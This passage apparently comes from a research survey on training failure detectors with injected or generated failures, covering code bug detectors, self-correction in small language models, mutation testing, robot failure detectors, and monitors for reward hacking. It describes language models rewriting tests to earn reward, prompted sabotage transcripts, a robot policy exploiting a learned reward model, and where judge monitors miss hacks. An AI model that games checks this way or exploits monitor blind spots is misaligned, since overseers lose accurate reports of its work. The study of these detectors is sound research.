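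Looking inside the network does not by itself solve the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examined language models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Small changes to a prompt, such as adding a random token, altered how harmful the answers were. How far the network's activity moved did not reliably predict the change in harmfulness, but movement in one particular direction did. The researchers fitted that direction to answers graded for harmfulness, so their method required examples of bad behaviour, whereas Pan and colleagues' detectors needed only a trusted policy.

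## Models taught to spot inserted mistakes in code and arithmetic

Unlike the detectors that Pan and colleagues tested, most learned monitors need examples of failure, and engineers often train them on failures they have inserted deliberately. Code and arithmetic are good places to test this shortcut because researchers can insert as many mistakes as they like, know where each one is, and compare the inserted mistakes with ones that programmers or models made unprompted.

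### One bug detector, three test sets

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* covers three kinds of bug in Python functions. The first is variable misuse, where the programmer uses the wrong variable. For example, one function in an image library should have checked both the horizontal and vertical shift of a picture, but the last of its four comparisons used the horizontal shift again. The second is a wrong operator, such as testing for equality instead of testing whether a list contains a value. The third is a function call with two arguments in the wrong order.

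For each kind, the researchers collected about 150,000 correct functions, put one randomly chosen bug into a copy of each, and trained a detector to tell the copies from the originals. The detector was based on CuBERT, a language model trained on code. They then tried a detector of variable misuse on three sets of functions:

- **Inserted bugs.** The set contained 336 correct functions and 336 with a randomly inserted bug. The detector was almost perfect.
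- **Real bugs.** The researchers replaced the inserted bugs with 336 real ones that programmers had later fixed. Precision fell by 7 percentage points and recall by 56.
- **Real bugs at a realistic rate.** The same 336 bugs now appeared among 61,539 correct functions. Precision was 3%.

Each step changes one thing, so the two causes are easy to separate. The first two sets contain the same correct functions and so produce the same number of false alarms, which means the whole loss comes from real bugs that the detector missed. The last two sets contain the same bugs, so recall stays the same, but precision collapses because there are now 183 correct functions for each buggy one.

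A similar detector from the main experiments found 119 of the 336 real bugs, or 35%. Its precision of 3.4% implies about 3,350 false alarms, which is 5.4% of the correct functions. Bugs were so rare that even if the detector had caught all 336 with the same number of false alarms, its precision would have been only 9%, too low to be practical. Bugs may be even rarer in whole repositories. At one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones, a ratio the researchers cite from earlier work, the detector's precision would be about 0.3%.

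Random insertion may also produce bugs that are too easy to spot. A variable picked at random from those available often looks out of place, while a programmer's mistake tends to look plausible, as the repeated horizontal check did. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### Injected bugs first, real bugs second

Their remedy is to train the detector in two phases. The first uses injected bugs and an equal number of correct functions. The second uses between 469 and 872 real bugs, depending on the kind of bug, mixed with 73,000 to 119,000 correct functions. The table compares this with four alternatives. Each cell gives precision, then recall, on test data where real bugs occur at a realistic rate.

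| Training | Variable misuse | Wrong operator | Swapped arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 3.4%, 35.4% | 9.7%, 49.1% | 1.3%, 39.8% |
| Real bugs only | 0%, 0% | 47.7%, 25.9% | 0%, 0% |
| Both mixed in one phase | 5.7%, 24.1% | 13.0%, 41.6% | 2.0%, 32.9% |
| Injected bugs, then injected bugs at a realistic rate | 35.6%, 6.3% | 26.9%, 5.9% | 44.2%, 7.7% |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs at a realistic rate | 64.8%, 13.7% | 52.3%, 44.0% | 73.7%, 5.7% |

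The training in the fourth row corrects the base rate but still uses only injected bugs. For variable misuse, this raised precision tenfold but cut recall from 35% to 6%, so the detector had mostly learned to raise fewer alarms. Replacing the injected bugs in the second phase with real ones, at the same base rate, then roughly doubled both precision and recall. For wrong operators, it doubled precision and raised recall more than sevenfold. Because the base rate didn't change in this last step, these gains can only come from using real bugs.

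The two-phase detector of wrong operators found 216 real bugs instead of 241, with fewer than a tenth as many false alarms. The detector of variable misuse found only 46 real bugs instead of 119, but its false alarms fell from about 3,350 to 25.

A detector can trade recall for precision by raising its threshold, so the researchers also compared average precision, which summarizes performance over all thresholds. For variable misuse and wrong operators, two-phase training gave an average precision three to four times as high as training on injected bugs alone or on the mixture. It had no clear advantage for swapped arguments, where the second phase may have done little except make the detector flag code less often.

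The injected bugs were still useful for training. Without them, the detectors of variable misuse and swapped arguments never reported a bug, because a few hundred bugs among so many correct functions were too few to learn from.

The researchers then ran the two-phase detectors on more than a thousand current open-source projects and checked 100 warnings of each kind by hand. Of the variable warnings, 50 were real bugs and 10 pointed to poor style, such as an unused variable. Of the operator warnings, only 6 were bugs and 80 concerned style, but after the researchers filtered out two common style complaints, a fresh sample contained 37 bugs. Argument warnings were the least accurate, with 17 bugs and 80 false alarms. Most of those false alarms involved functions specific to one project, whose correct argument order the detector could not have learned.

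### Bugs chosen by a learned selector

If random bugs are too easy, a program could choose harder or more natural ones. BugLab, an earlier system, trains a selector alongside the detector to decide which bugs to insert. The researchers used both random bugs and BugLab's bugs to train a graph neural network, which represents a program as a set of connected parts.

With the selector, the network flagged more real bugs but correctly located about as many as before. The share of real variable misuses it flagged rose from 36% to 51%, and the share of wrong operators from 43% to 56%, though precision fell. A useful detector also has to point to the faulty place, and the share it both flagged and located went from 15.8% to 15.5% for variable misuses and from 36% to 37% for wrong operators. Most of the additional detections were buggy functions that the network had flagged for the wrong reason.

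The selector made more of a difference when the networks were then trained on real bugs. After this second phase of training on real wrong-operator bugs, the network first trained on BugLab's bugs found 32% of them, compared with 12% for the network first trained on random bugs, and its precision was slightly higher. The two were about equal on swapped arguments, and neither found more than four of the 336 variable-misuse bugs. BugLab trains its selector without real bugs, so nothing in that training pushes it towards realistic ones.

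### Errors inserted into multiplication and Sudoku

A detector trained on random bugs could miss real ones simply because its training did not include them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, largely ruled out this explanation for multiplication. They wanted language models to notice and fix errors in their own working. Engineers had done something similar for a self-driving policy that tended to drift out of its lane. They randomly shifted its camera view during training and taught it to steer back.

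Wu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 by 4 Sudoku puzzles step by step. They inserted one to four errors at random places in 20% of the training examples. For example, one step in computing 1234 × 5678 is to add 9,872 and 86,380, which makes 96,252. The altered example gives 106,252, continues with "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeats the step correctly. They trained the models to predict the admission and the correction but not the error. They also trained a version of each model on only correct examples.

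Wu and colleagues read errors that Qwen2.5 and another model made in multiplication, then wrote a program to insert similar ones. Half of the errors it inserted into additions were carrying mistakes, and most of the others changed one or two digits. In Sudoku, half of the inserted errors were illegal moves and the other half were moves that the numbers on the board did not yet force.

Each test cut off a worked solution straight after its first error and had the model continue. Either the program had inserted the error or the sister model had made it. To pass, the model had to admit the mistake in its next step and get the step after that right.

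| Model and task | Inserted errors recognized | Own errors recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognition dropped sharply in every case except Qwen2.5 on multiplication. Even there, the share of errors that the model went on to correct fell from 99% to 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the same error a quarter of the time.

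The training therefore did little to improve the final answers. Multiplication accuracy rose by less than 5 points for every model. Sudoku accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 and not at all for Gemma 3.

Checking a multiplication is about as hard as doing it, but that does not seem to explain the drop in recognition, which was just as severe in Sudoku. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one. Giving more weight to the corrections in training did not help, and making the models' choice of words more random left a large gap.

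### Why covering the errors was not enough

Wu and colleagues measured how often the inserted errors included the models' own. They collected 100 faulty multiplications from each sister model, cut each one off just before its first error, and had their program generate 10,000 errors for that step. These included the model's exact error in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for Gemma 3 and 96.0% for Llama 3.2. For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors and 30% of Gemma 3's, the program produced the exact error more than 15% of the time.

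Gemma 3 is therefore the most informative case. Almost all of its own errors were ones the program could have inserted, yet it missed four in five of them. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a model's own errors depend on context. The program inserts errors at random places, whereas the model makes them at the steps that are hard for it.

Suppose a model gets one addition in 100 wrong, always in the same way, and checks each written step by redoing the addition. A program that inserts errors at random places puts 99% of them into additions the model can do, so the model notices at least 99% of the inserted errors. It notices none of its own errors, because it repeats the same wrong answer when it checks. This happens even if the program can generate every error the model makes.

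Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but the repeated errors are consistent with this explanation. A model that admits a mistake and then writes it again has apparently learned when to apologize but has not found a different way to do the sum.

The picture may also explain the exception. Qwen2.5's sister model solved 92% of the multiplications, so its few errors may have been slips that a separately trained version would not repeat. The program also matched Qwen2.5's errors best, as expected, since Wu and colleagues had designed it using those errors.

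The Sudoku result is harder to interpret because coverage was not measured there. Some of the drop from 94% to 8% could come from kinds of error the program never inserted. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a larger one might be better at checking a step by a different method.

Wu and colleagues see their results as a reason to train models on their own errors, as reinforcement learning does. They also prompted a language model to write more realistic errors, but its output often included a statement that it was making a mistake, or a mistake that nobody would make.

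### Mutants as a yardstick for tests

Software engineers have a much older and less demanding use for artificial faults, which is to evaluate tests rather than to train a detector. In mutation testing, a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" turned into "less than or equal". The mutation score of a set of tests is the share of these copies, called mutants, that it catches. Engineers use the score to judge how well the tests catch faults in general.

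Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults in five Java programs. For each fault, they ran the developers' tests with and without the test that exposed it. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if adding that test also caught at least one more mutant, which was true of 73% of the faults.

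Part of that figure reflects how much code the tests run, because a test that runs untested code will usually catch some mutants there. The added test caught additional mutants 94% of the time when it ran untested code and 59% of the time when it did not.

The other 27% were 95 faults. Better tools could have produced suitable mutants for 32 of them, including six in which the programmer had swapped two arguments. For the remaining 63, or about 17% of all faults, Just and colleagues saw no obvious small change that would produce a suitable mutant. Most of these were wrong algorithms. A few depended on context, as the language models' errors did. In one, a programmer read a value directly instead of calling a function that first checks whether the value exists. The existing tests already caught every mutant of that function, so none of the mutants pointed to the place where the programmer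 had forgotten to call it.

Just and colleagues also found that sets of tests with higher mutation scores were more likely to detect real faults. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that larger sets catch more mutants and more real faults alike. They found correlations of mostly 0.35 to 0.75 between mutation score and fault detection across sets of different sizes, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 among sets of equal size. Most faults had at least one mutant that behaved very much like them, but only about 1% of all mutants resembled a given fault even moderately, and the other 99% obscured the relationship.

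Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) replied in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set* that fixing the size of the test sets distorts the correlation. In one of their cases, 42% of all available tests detected the fault, so a set of ten tests picked at random would include at least one that detected it 99.6% of the time. When nearly every set detects the fault, detection cannot correlate with anything, however good the mutants are. For another fault, which only one test detected, fixing the size made the correlation stronger.

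The two sides agree more about whether mutants help in choosing tests. Papadakis and colleagues found that test sets in the top tenth by mutation score detected real faults more often than random sets of the same size, by an average of 11 percentage points in the Java programs and 46 in a group of C programs. Chen and colleagues found that picking tests by the mutants they catch works better than picking them at random. The best method in their comparison first picks tests until they run all the code that the available tests can reach, then picks more by the mutants they catch.

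Later evidence supports the same conclusion. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Fraser and Just, 2021) analyzed almost 15 million mutants and found that developers who used them wrote more and better tests. It also reports that mutation testing would have flagged a gap in the tests when serious faults, since fixed, were introduced. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) examined 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only a tenth of the mutants were strongly coupled to any fault.

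Artificial faults may work better for tests than for the bug detectors because a test runs the program and compares the result with the right answer, so the look of an inserted change can't affect the outcome. A test written to catch a mutant therefore tends to catch other faults that spoil the same result. The sanitizers that expose memory errors during fuzzing have a similar advantage.

How hard an inserted fault is to detect also depends on who inserts it. Andrews (2005) concluded that automatically generated mutants are similar to real faults, while faults that people insert by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. The bugs that researchers plant to compare fuzzers, by contrast, are too easy to find.

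### A critic trained on bugs that people inserted

OpenAI used hand-inserted bugs to train CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 generation that reviews code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. The programmers could run an existing critic on the altered code, and were asked to make sure that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The inserted bugs therefore came from a search for failures the critic could miss, unlike the random bugs in the earlier experiments.

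The same programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings and trained the critic to score well on it. In most versions, the critic also generated 28 candidate critiques and picked one by combining the reward model's score with a bonus for covering more problems.

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on new inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a reviewer had already caught. Reviewers preferred the critic's work to that of human programmers more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. The critic's advantage was smaller on natural bugs, but it did not nearly disappear as it did for the small models in Sudoku.

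The inserted bugs contributed to this. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered answers, the critics did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs, according to automated ratings by GPT-4. Reviewers often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed much more when they had a known bug to refer to. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the inserted bugs helped mainly by making these rankings more reliable, so the improvement on natural bugs may not be due to a similarity between the two kinds of bug.

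Without the search over candidates, the critic also learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs in its training data, and its reviews of natural bugs could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT. The search made the reviews more complete but also increased the number of false claims. Even the finished critic invented bugs and raised trivial complaints considerably more often than human reviewers did. All the code in these tests contained a known bug, so the tests did not measure how many false alarms the critic would raise on mostly correct code, where the detectors of random bugs had failed.

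McAleese and colleagues found that natural bugs a reviewer had already caught were also less severe than the inserted bugs and easier for people to spot, so mistakes that people missed make a better test. They ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second reviewers without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's ability, because the 24% covers only answers it criticized, and a critique may sway the person reading it. Still, some of what the critic had learned from inserted bugs in Python evidently carried over to very different mistakes.

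Training on inserted bugs did not carry over to the hardest natural bugs that McAleese and colleagues tried. They had ChatGPT attempt difficult competition problems many times, then paired solutions that passed all the tests with solutions that failed. Programmers had 20 minutes to decide which was which without running the code. An early critic, which did not search over candidate critiques, gave them no significant help. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because the critic had only one attempt at each review, whereas ChatGPT had needed many samples to find correct solutions.

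## Robot failure detectors trained on disturbed demonstrations

Robots often learn to handle objects from demonstrations in which a person or a script completes the task. Engineers can turn these recordings into examples of failure, for instance by shifting where the gripper closes or making it close too late. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to build a failure detector for several kinds of robot task. The detector learned from about 31,000 examples, half of them failures.

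### How Guardian's failures are made

Before a robot moves, Guardian judges whether the robot's plan, a list of subtasks, fits the instruction. After each subtask, Guardian compares pictures from before and after and judges whether the subtask succeeded.

Pacaud and colleagues made faulty plans by having a language model substitute a wrong object or location, or by having a program delete, reorder or add steps. They made faulty executions by taking successful runs of 52 simulated tasks, picking a subtask at random and changing the robot's actions. The gripper might stay open, miss the object slightly, take the wrong object or leave the right one in the wrong place. They chose these types of failure using earlier lists and an analysis of how real policies fail.

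The recordings of real robots could not be rerun, so failures were created without changing the robot's movements. Either the instruction was rewritten so that the recording no longer matched it, or the final picture was replaced with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened. The real-robot half of the failure data therefore contains no physical failures.

Pacaud and colleagues built the detector by fine-tuning InternVL3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that handles images and text. They trained it to describe the images, reason about them and then give a verdict. A larger model, given the true cause of each failure, wrote the reasoning in the training examples.

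### Three failures per task

To check whether the generated failures were realistic, Pacaud and colleagues ran a policy called 3D-LOTUS++ on 92 simulated tasks and hand-labelled three of its failures on each task. They report that the mix of failure types was similar to that in their generated data.

That makes 276 failures, enough to estimate how common the main types are overall. If a type makes up 20% of failures, its share of a sample this size should usually fall between 15% and 25%. But three failures per task are too few to learn much about any single task. A type that makes up a quarter of a task's failures would be missing from 42% of samples of three.

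The comparison also covers only one policy and uses categories the researchers defined themselves. Two failures can both count as imprecise grasps even if one gripper misses by a millimetre and the other by several centimetres. The multiplication errors that Wu and colleagues inserted matched a model's own errors much more closely, yet one of their models still missed most of its own errors. The similar mix of failure categories is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a real policy's failures.

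### Accuracy on real robots

UR5-Fail provides a more direct test. Pacaud and colleagues ran 3D-LOTUS++ on a real robot arm and labelled each subtask as a success or a failure, so the faulty executions are on-policy failures. The faulty plans, however, came from the same generator as the training data. In the older RoboFail dataset, a person operated the robot remotely. The table compares Guardian's accuracy with that of GPT-4o, a much larger general model with no special training on these failures.

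| Test | Cases | Guardian | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR5-Fail, executions | 140 | 77% | 77% |
| UR5-Fail, plans | 140 | 89% | 85% |
| RoboFail, executions | 153 | 86% | 80% |
| RoboFail, plans | 30 | 70% | 67% |

Guardian did no better than GPT-4o on the only comparison with on-policy failures, and its lead on RoboFail plans was a single case. But training did raise the small model's accuracy, averaged over plans and executions, from 73% to 83% on UR5-Fail and from 65% to 78% on RoboFail. The gains on these two real-robot tests were roughly half to two-thirds of the gain on new generated failures, which was about 20 percentage points.

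This required both sources of training data. Accuracy on UR5-Fail was 72% with only simulated failures and 68% with only the relabelled real recordings, both slightly below the untrained model's.

Guardian was best at detecting failures that are easy to see. In tests that mixed generated and real executions, it caught 96% of failures where nothing happened, but only 61% of those where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. Overall, it caught 76% of failed executions and wrongly flagged 9% of successful ones. At those rates, if a robot failed at 100 of 1,000 subtasks, Guardian would raise 76 correct alarms and 81 false ones.

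Even so, the detector was useful to a working robot. Pacaud and colleagues let the robot replan and retry up to three times whenever the detector flagged a failure. They tested three tasks under normal conditions and again while a person moved or swapped the objects.

| Detector | Successes, normal | Successes, with interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Untrained InternVL3-8B | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
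| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained model had the same number of retries, so extra attempts alone don't explain Guardian's advantage over it. Nobody caused failures on purpose in the normal runs, so Guardian's advantage there is the best evidence that training on generated failures helps detect the failures a policy produces on its own.

### Checking that a disturbance caused a failure

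A robot may still complete its task after being disturbed. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a world model on disturbed demonstrations from a simulator, 242 that failed and 580 that still succeeded. A world model is a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions, and this one also scores how promising they are. With correct labels, successful actions scored 0.282 higher than failed ones on average. When Xu and colleagues labelled every disturbed run a failure, the gap shrank to 0.103.

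*DenseReward* avoids such mislabelling by checking each run against the simulator's record of where the object was. It divides a task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, and uses a different disturbance to cause each kind of failure. To cause a collision, it plans the motion without obstacle avoidance. To cause a drop, it rotates the gripper at random while the arm carries the object. It keeps a run labelled as a missed grasp only if the object barely moved, and a run labelled as a drop only if the arm had held the object well above the table.

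*Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents Dream2Fix, which generates failures without a simulator. It starts from recordings of real robots and uses a world model to generate video of what would have happened if the gripper had closed late, weakly or not at all, or if random noise had shifted the arm sideways. Li and colleagues chose these types of failure partly because current world models can reproduce them reliably.

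Generated video can show impossible events, so every clip has to pass several checks. One model checks whether the intended failure is visible and the picture is free of serious distortion. Another estimates the arm's movement from the images and compares it with the recorded movement. Other checks test for impossible joint motion and for points in the scene that jump or vanish. Together, the checks rejected 41.9% of the clips, perhaps including some realistic failures that were hard to see.

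Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, another open model, on the clips that passed. They tested it on new generated clips and on 100 recordings of a real robot. The model had to recognize failures and propose corrections, with partial credit for getting some of the details right.

| Model | Success or failure, generated | Success or failure, real | Correction, generated | Correction, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
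| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 56.7% | 93.0% | 14.3% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on Dream2Fix | 95.0% | 82.0% | 81.3% | 47.2% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, untrained | 67.9% | 98.0% | 17.9% | 37.4% |

Training made the model much better at recognizing generated failures and worse at recognizing real ones. The comparison may overstate how well the untrained models recognize real failures, because Li and colleagues describe the real recordings as a failure test set. If most of the recordings are failures, a model that labels nearly everything a failure would score well. Training did improve corrections on real recordings, but by much less than on generated ones.

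Li and colleagues also tried the corrections on failures that OpenVLA, a widely used robot policy, produced on its own. The trained model's corrections rescued 40% of them and Gemini-3-Flash's rescued 30%, a difference of at most five runs out of 50. The rescue rate counts only failed runs, so it does not account for false alarms.

The model in *DenseReward*, which scores a robot's progress from 0 to 1 at every moment, also did worse on real data. Its average error was 0.259 on recordings of real robots but at most 0.081 on each of three simulated sources. Training without any failures raised the overall error from 0.081 to 0.131, so the generated failures were useful. The tests measured progress scores and their use in control, but did not separately measure how well the model detects a policy's own failures.

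Xu and colleagues trained one copy of their world model on 140 failures from disturbed demonstrations and another on 140 failures that a policy had produced itself, keeping the rest of the training the same. The gap in scores between successful and failed actions was 0.124 for the first copy and 0.014 for the second. But the test also used disturbed demonstrations, which favoured the first copy. Learning from a policy's failures did little to help the model detect failures caused by disturbances, but the test did not measure how well either copy would recognize new failures by a policy.

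### Learning the injection rule

Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, objects to creating failures by editing labels, because a detector can learn the editing rule instead of what a failure looks like. Bedi does not test this claim. The objection could apply to Guardian's relabelled recordings, because a detector could learn how a language model tends to rewrite instructions. Training on those recordings alone raised accuracy on others of the same kind from 69% to 86% but lowered it on UR5-Fail, as expected if the model had learned such a rule. However, adding simulated failures reversed the drop on UR5-Fail, so the model cannot have learned only that rule.

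Bedi instead disturbed the surroundings in a simulator, where the simulated physics determined whether each run failed. A script controlled two robot arms that either passed a cube between them or inserted a peg into a socket. Bedi randomly varied the object's position, angle and friction, then kept 500 runs of each task that the robot's sensors had reported as successful. But 48% of those cube runs and 32% of those peg runs had failed. These are silent failures, which the robot does not detect.

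One detector used only the speeds of the arms' joints, and another used the object's position and visible area in the final picture. On test runs, the joint detector caught 97% of the silent failures with the cube but only 65% of those with the peg. The picture detector caught 99% with the cube and 94% with the peg.

Bedi warns that the joint detector's results are too optimistic. It relied on speed differences of around one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensor noise would hide. The script also steered the arm towards the peg's actual position, so the arm's path partly revealed how far Bedi had moved the peg. Runs that later failed already differed from the others in the first 100 time steps. A difference that early probably reflects the disturbance more than the failure, so the detector may have learned something like an injection rule even though every label was correct.

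Genuine failures can also mislead a detector if they all come from one policy. *Foresight* (2026) describes a task in which a robot must pick up a toy lion and then a banana. After missing the lion, one policy may fail, while another picks up the banana and goes back for the lion. A detector trained only on the first policy may mistake this recovery for a failure. The predictor that Uesato and colleagues built for simulated agents avoided much of this problem because it learned from earlier versions of the agent under test.

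### Detectors that learn only from successes

A detector can be trained without examples of failure if it learns what success looks like and flags departures from it. In *RAFAIL*, Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026) trained such a detector on only 12 successful demonstrations of each of three tasks. It tracks pairs of objects, such as a cup and the bowl it should be emptied into, and raises an alarm when a pair that matters at that stage of the task looks unlike the demonstrations.

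Schneider and colleagues tested RAFAIL on 178 runs of a learned policy on a real robot arm, with unusual object positions and unrelated objects in the background. The policy failed in 135 runs. RAFAIL caught 58.5% of the failures and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the successes. Its accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes averaged 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative tested. Guardian's 77% accuracy on the executions in UR5-Fail is a similar measure, because that test has about as many successes as failures, but the tasks differ too much to rank the two detectors.

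Deciding which departures matter is difficult. When Schneider and colleagues made RAFAIL treat every pair as important at all times, it caught 85.9% of failures but also flagged 69.8% of successes as failures. Small errors in an object's position can also go unnoticed because they fall within the normal variation among successful runs.

*Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) detects failures by comparing each object's path with its path in successful demonstrations and by checking whether the objects move together in the usual way. The paper measures accuracy as the correlation between alarms and failures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With alarm thresholds set from successful runs alone, the method scored 0.68 on four tasks from an existing collection and 0.64 on two new tasks, compared with 0.22 and 0.33 for the best earlier methods. However, people operated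 the robot by remote control in the existing collection, so those results do not concern a policy's own failures. The method also tracks only the centre of each object, so it cannot detect that a cup is in the right place but upside down.

### When the detector supplies the reward

The policies in these detection tests were not rewarded for fooling the detector, so their failures were accidental. When a detector's score is used as a reward, a policy can gain by fooling it. *DenseReward* added its progress score to the reward while training a real robot further. The robot then stacked cups in eight of ten attempts and put a ball in a basket in seven of ten, compared with six and four after the same training without the score.

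Higher success does not rule out reward hacking. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward from Robometer, a model that evaluates videos of robots. Before this training, Robometer separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 85%, but in most of the failures the robot achieved little. For failures in which it opened the wrong drawer, the AUROC was only 54%, close to guessing.

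Training with Robometer as the reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. With a reward based on whether the right drawer opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer far higher than achieving little, so training made this failure more common even though it scored no higher than success.

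The problem persisted when Luo and colleagues moved the policies to a physical robot. Policies trained on Robometer's score opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before that training. Their success rate also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so an engineer who tracked only successes would have seen an improvement.

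## Monitors for reward hacking in language models

Developers use two main kinds of monitor to watch for reward hacking in language models. A judge is a second language model that reads a transcript of the first model's work and rates how suspicious it looks. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activity. Testing either kind requires examples of reward hacking, and so does training a probe.

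### Where the examples come from

The easiest way to get examples of reward hacking is to ask a model for them. School of Reward Hacks contains short tasks with an exploitable score and answers in which GPT-4o exploits it. Jozdien collected similar answers from Claude Sonnet 4 to coding and literary questions, and Matonski's Reward-Hacking Prompts has both honest and cheating solutions to 50 computing problems.

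Natural hacks, which models produce without being asked to, are harder to collect. In Countdown-Code, a model can earn its reward by solving an arithmetic puzzle or by rewriting the test, and some models rewrite the test unprompted. The 325 training runs that Deng and colleagues used to predict the onset of hacking are a much larger source, with more than 19.3 million attempts. But a detector labelled the hacks, so the labels cover only those it could detect.

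Some collections mix natural and prompted transcripts. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, built MALT this way because it had no reliable examples for checking its own monitors. Researchers can also train a model to hack and then record its internal activations. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used *School of Reward Hacks* for this, and its monitor learned from one model trained only on hacks and another trained only on harmless examples.

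### Hacks written to order

Realistic synthetic hacks can take a lot of work to produce. For TRACE, presented in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 use a list of 54 types of hack to write conversations between a user and a coding agent, including simulated tool use. They told it to write hacks that emerge gradually and take critical thinking to detect, and let it search the web for realistic problems. The model also wrote harmless conversations that resemble a particular hack but do not contain it.

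Automatic checks then tested whether each conversation was realistic and its hack detectable, and three software engineers reviewed those that passed. They accepted about 81%, leaving 268 conversations with hacks and 249 without. The engineers rejected more of the subjective types of hack, such as code that games a limit on complexity. As with the injected robot failures, filtering may have removed some hacks because they were hard to recognize.

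The best monitor, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it was given one conversation at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the hacked and harmless classes. Models had more trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than with hacks visible in the form of the code, while people did well on both.

### The same monitors on several sources

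In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined parts of eleven public datasets into a collection of 92,761 entries in a common format. They tested six language models as judges on 5,021 examples from six of the datasets. The judges read each transcript without knowing its source and estimated the probability of reward hacking.

The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 96.2% across all the examples. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was almost as good and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless examples. GPT-5 Nano had an AUROC of 81.7% and wrongly flagged 35.3%.

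Among the judges that covered all six sources, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other four sources. MALT and TRACE consist of long transcripts in which an agent uses tools, so the gap could mean that judges will do worse on real agents. But the sources also differ in tasks, types of hack, length, format, and how people obtained and checked the examples. The experiment cannot separate these causes, so Quan and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. GPT-5 Nano was more accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other four.

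The results for each type of hack suggest that most of the gap comes from TRACE. Quan and colleagues classify 407 of the 419 MALT transcripts in the test as deception, and none of the other five sources contributes to that category. The four judges were 90% to 92% accurate on deception, so their accuracy on TRACE must have been only about 65% to 75%. Tool use alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. Both the hacks and the harmless conversations in TRACE were designed to be hard to classify, which may matter more. The test left out 153 of the longest MALT transcripts, so it may understate how hard long transcripts are to classify.

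Natural hacks were a small part of this test. Nearly all the MALT hacks in it are acts of sabotage, which METR apparently prompted, so most of the natural hacks came from Countdown-Code. The four judges were 98% to 100% accurate on Countdown-Code. But it contributes only one kind of hack, the removal of a check from the test file, so the judges' accuracy is little evidence that natural hacks are generally easy to detect.

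### Training on some sources and testing on another

Quan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to answer yes or no to whether a transcript contains reward hacking. Each time, they trained it on five of the six sources and tested it on the sixth. The table gives the AUROC on the held-out source, averaged over three training runs.

| Source left out | How the hacks arose | Before training | After training on the other five |
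|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | Prompted | 86.9% | 72.9% |
| Jozdien | Prompted | 74.5% | 98.4% |
| TRACE | Written to order | 71.6% | 74.2% |
| MALT | Mostly prompted | 88.1% | 93.7% |
| Countdown-Code | Unprompted | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Matonski | Prompted | 97.7% | 98.2% |

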